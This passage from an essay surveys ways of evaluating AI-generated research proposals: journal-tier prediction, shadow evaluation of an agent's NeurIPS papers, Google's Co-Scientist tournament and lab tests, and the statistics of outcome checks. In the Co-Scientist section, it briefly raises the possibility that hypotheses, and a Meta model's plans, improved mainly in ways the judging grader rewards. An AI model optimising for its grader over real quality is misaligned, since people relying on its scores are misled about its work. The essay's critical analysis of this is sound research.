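The figure for the editors' majority vote covers only the 89 of 120 pitches on which they did not tie, and would probably be slightly lower if it included the other 31. Editors with longer careers, more confidence or more knowledge of the topic were no more accurate. The fine-tuned models were trained on about 4,500 earlier pitches labeled with their journals' tiers. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, did best.

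The leading models were much better at comparing pitches than at placing them in tiers, where they scored 31.1%. Shown two pitches and asked which came from the better journal, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reached 84.3%, up from 76.0% before fine-tuning. The leading models' main weakness was deciding where one tier ended and the next began. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, which resembles the leniency toward unsound proposals in SoundnessBench.

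A journal's tier records what editors accepted, and Gong and colleagues call it a proxy for quality. All 120 pitches came from published articles, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can tell publishable ideas from hopeless ones. Standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 was right only 46.7% of the time on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, probably because journals have become harder to get into.

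Publication, citations and experimental results can rank the same work differently. For the Meta study's goal of rewriting the manuals for software tools, an experiment would show whether models make fewer mistakes with the new manuals. Reviewers for a journal or conference would also want the method to be new, so they might reject a simple fix that works perfectly. Citations would depend on how many other people work on the problem and whether the method came from a famous laboratory. A careful demonstration that no rewriting method helps would fail as an invention, but it might save other groups months of work.

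Tong and colleagues trained judges on citations. Gong and colleagues argue against this because citations take years to accumulate and partly reflect the prestige of the journal and the authors' connections. The objection is reasonable, but journal tiers have some of the same problems, since editors' tastes and fashions also influence what leading journals publish. The choice of training data should depend on the judge's purpose. An editor might reasonably want a judge trained on journal decisions, whereas a company that needs a working method should prefer one trained on experiments.

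The first of Si's studies shows that a ranker can predict one kind of judgement much better than another. The agent's ranker could tell accepted from rejected conference papers, rewritten as proposals, 71.4% of the time, but it agreed with the study's reviewers about new ideas 53.3% of the time. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so part of the drop comes from disagreement among them.

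### Shadow evaluation

Another approach is to let an AI system do the whole project and have someone who knows the problem well grade the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this shadow evaluation. The system receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. The paper's authors grade its work as they would a conference submission.

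The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on controlling a chatbot's personality and the other on detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate computing credits for its experiments. It produced a full paper on each question. The authors gave the agent's paper on chatbot personality an overall score of 2 out of 6, a rejection, and its other paper a 1, a strong rejection.

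The agent handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem by itself. Its research judgment was much worse. On the question about tables, it tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the paper, called this inference "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent also spent less than half of its model budget in both projects.

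Authors make unusually good graders because they have spent months on the question and know which shortcuts fail and which results would be surprising. A conference reviewer may have a few hours and little knowledge of the topic. But authors also have a stake in their own approach, and here they knew that AI had written the papers. The scientists whom Bao and colleagues surveyed preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and authors grading rival answers to their own question may do the same. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation, whose core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

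This stake probably did not decide the two results. Both authors said that the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, so a preference for familiar ideas should have helped the agent at the start. Both papers would also have been rejected without review because they exceeded the conference's page limit. The agent's own AI reviewer, which had no approach to defend, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the authors, but listed them among minor complaints and usually gave a "weak reject".

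An author's stake could matter more in a closer case, where the author might give a 3 to a competent paper that an outsider would give a 4. The team could test this by having uninvolved specialists grade the agent's paper and the authors' paper side by side, without knowing which is which. Kirgis and colleagues invite other experts to judge the agent's work, but they could release only one of the two papers because the other study was still private.

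In *Nature*'s August 2026 news report, one expert also blamed the setup, arguing that the agent had too few guardrails and that tighter control software would solve some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures. This time the agent used its whole budget in about two days, mostly to try out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

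The authors found the agent's initial hypotheses reasonable and interesting, and a panel that saw only those hypotheses might have given them good marks. The projects failed later, when the agent abandoned its ideas too soon and tested them on datasets that were too small or artificial. Good marks for a plan therefore do not show that the system that wrote it can carry it out, and a project can fail even if its plan was good.

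Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, measure results directly, so the score doesn't depend on a grader with a stake in it. They asked agents to invent a training technique and compared the improvement with that from a recent human technique, taken from a paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. A measured gain is harder to dispute than an author's grade, but this method works only where a single number captures success, and the comparison covers just one technique so far.

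Scientists can also set the conditions for success in advance. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at national laboratories did this for follow-up work that nobody had published. None of 135 papers by AI agents met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Graders who see only a finished paper could miss such failures, because a paper can look sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described.

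### How Google assessed Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist is one of the few systems whose proposals have gone through automated ranking, expert review and laboratory tests. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe it as a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models. Some agents propose hypotheses, while others criticize them, revise them or compare them in a tournament.

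The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and more if the loser had a higher rating. Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses Co-Scientist produced later in a run had higher ratings than the early ones. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, its hypotheses were eventually rated above those of rival models and above experts' best guesses.

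These ratings are weak evidence of quality, because the system uses feedback from the tournament to improve its hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues note that the rating is not a direct target, but the later hypotheses may still have improved partly in ways that only the tournament's judge rewards, much as the Meta model's later plans scored well with its training grader. Four separate model judges also ranked Co-Scientist's answers first on the 15 goals. Two of them were OpenAI models, so self-preference within the Gemini family does not explain the result.

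For 11 of these goals, the experts who wrote them ranked answers from Co-Scientist and three other models. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking of 11 goals would give an average of 2.5 with a standard error of about 0.34, so Co-Scientist's average is less than half a standard error better than random. Gottweis and colleagues say that the experts' preferences appear to match the Elo ratings, but these rankings are almost as consistent with the experts having no preference. The paper also says that the samples are too small for reliable conclusions.

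The laboratory tests were more concrete.

| Test | How experts chose the candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukemia | Five from the 30 top-ranked | Three reduced the survival of leukemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against that leukemia | The top three after expert review | One did so clearly |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | Three top-ranked targets | Drugs for two reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |

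In another test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between bacterial species. A research group had already found the answer but had not published it, and Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. This resembles a shadow evaluation, except that a known finding replaced the author's grade. The match is impressive, but it covers only one question, which the researchers had chosen themselves.

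Even the successes need careful reading. The new leukemia candidate, KIRA6, halved the growth of one type of leukemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. It took 180 nanomolar to do the same to non-cancerous control cells, which is the kind of gap a doctor would want. But two other types of leukemia cell took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so against those types the drug was harder on the healthy cells than on the cancer.

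The model judges clearly favored Co-Scientist, but the experts barely did. The laboratory tests instead measured whether its candidates had an effect, and some of the best ones did. These tests could not show that its ranking was useful, because experts had picked the most promising drug candidates from only the top of the list. To test the ranking, researchers would have to include some candidates from further down. To separate the experts' contribution, they would also have to test some that the experts had rejected.

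### Outcomes are an imperfect standard too

Carrying out plans takes so much time and money that most studies have few cases. When three of five drugs work, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. If a panel's preferred plan truly turns out better 60% of the time, a study would need about 194 pairs of plans to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from guessing. At the 103 hours per project in Si's study, carrying out both plans in every pair would take about 40,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person.

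A panel's scores can look less predictive than they are when only the top-scoring proposals are carried out. Suppose a panel's scores correlate at 0.5 with results across all proposals, but a laboratory carries out only the 10% with the highest scores. Because these proposals differ much less in score than the full set, the correlation among them drops to about 0.23. A researcher who looked only at the finished projects would conclude the panel was nearly useless, although it had done a reasonable job of removing the weak proposals. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random within topics, but 23 of their 66 recruits still dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons.

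Results also depend on who does the work. In Si's study, the people carrying out human ideas spent an average of 113 hours, compared with 94 for AI ideas, and the extra 19 hours could have improved their results. But the people with AI ideas knew their topics slightly better, and reviewers rated the two groups' code equally highly. Random assignment makes such differences as likely to help one side as the other, but 43 projects are too few for them to cancel out reliably.

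Giving the same plan to several teams would show how much the team matters. Suppose the plan accounts for a third of the variation in results, and the team and luck account for the rest. If one team carries out each of two plans, the better plan will produce the better result only about 70% of the time, so even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong on about 30% of pairs. With three teams per plan, the better plan would have the better average result about 78% of the time.

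Forecasters also need to know in advance which stage of testing will count, because a panel that predicts a drug will work can be right about cells but wrong about patients. Binimetinib, one of the three existing drugs that worked in the leukemia test, stopped most of the leukemia cell types at very low concentrations. Yet in an earlier clinical trial, it had done little by itself for patients with a mutated form of the disease who had already had many treatments. Gottweis and colleagues propose it for newly diagnosed patients instead, which only another trial could test.
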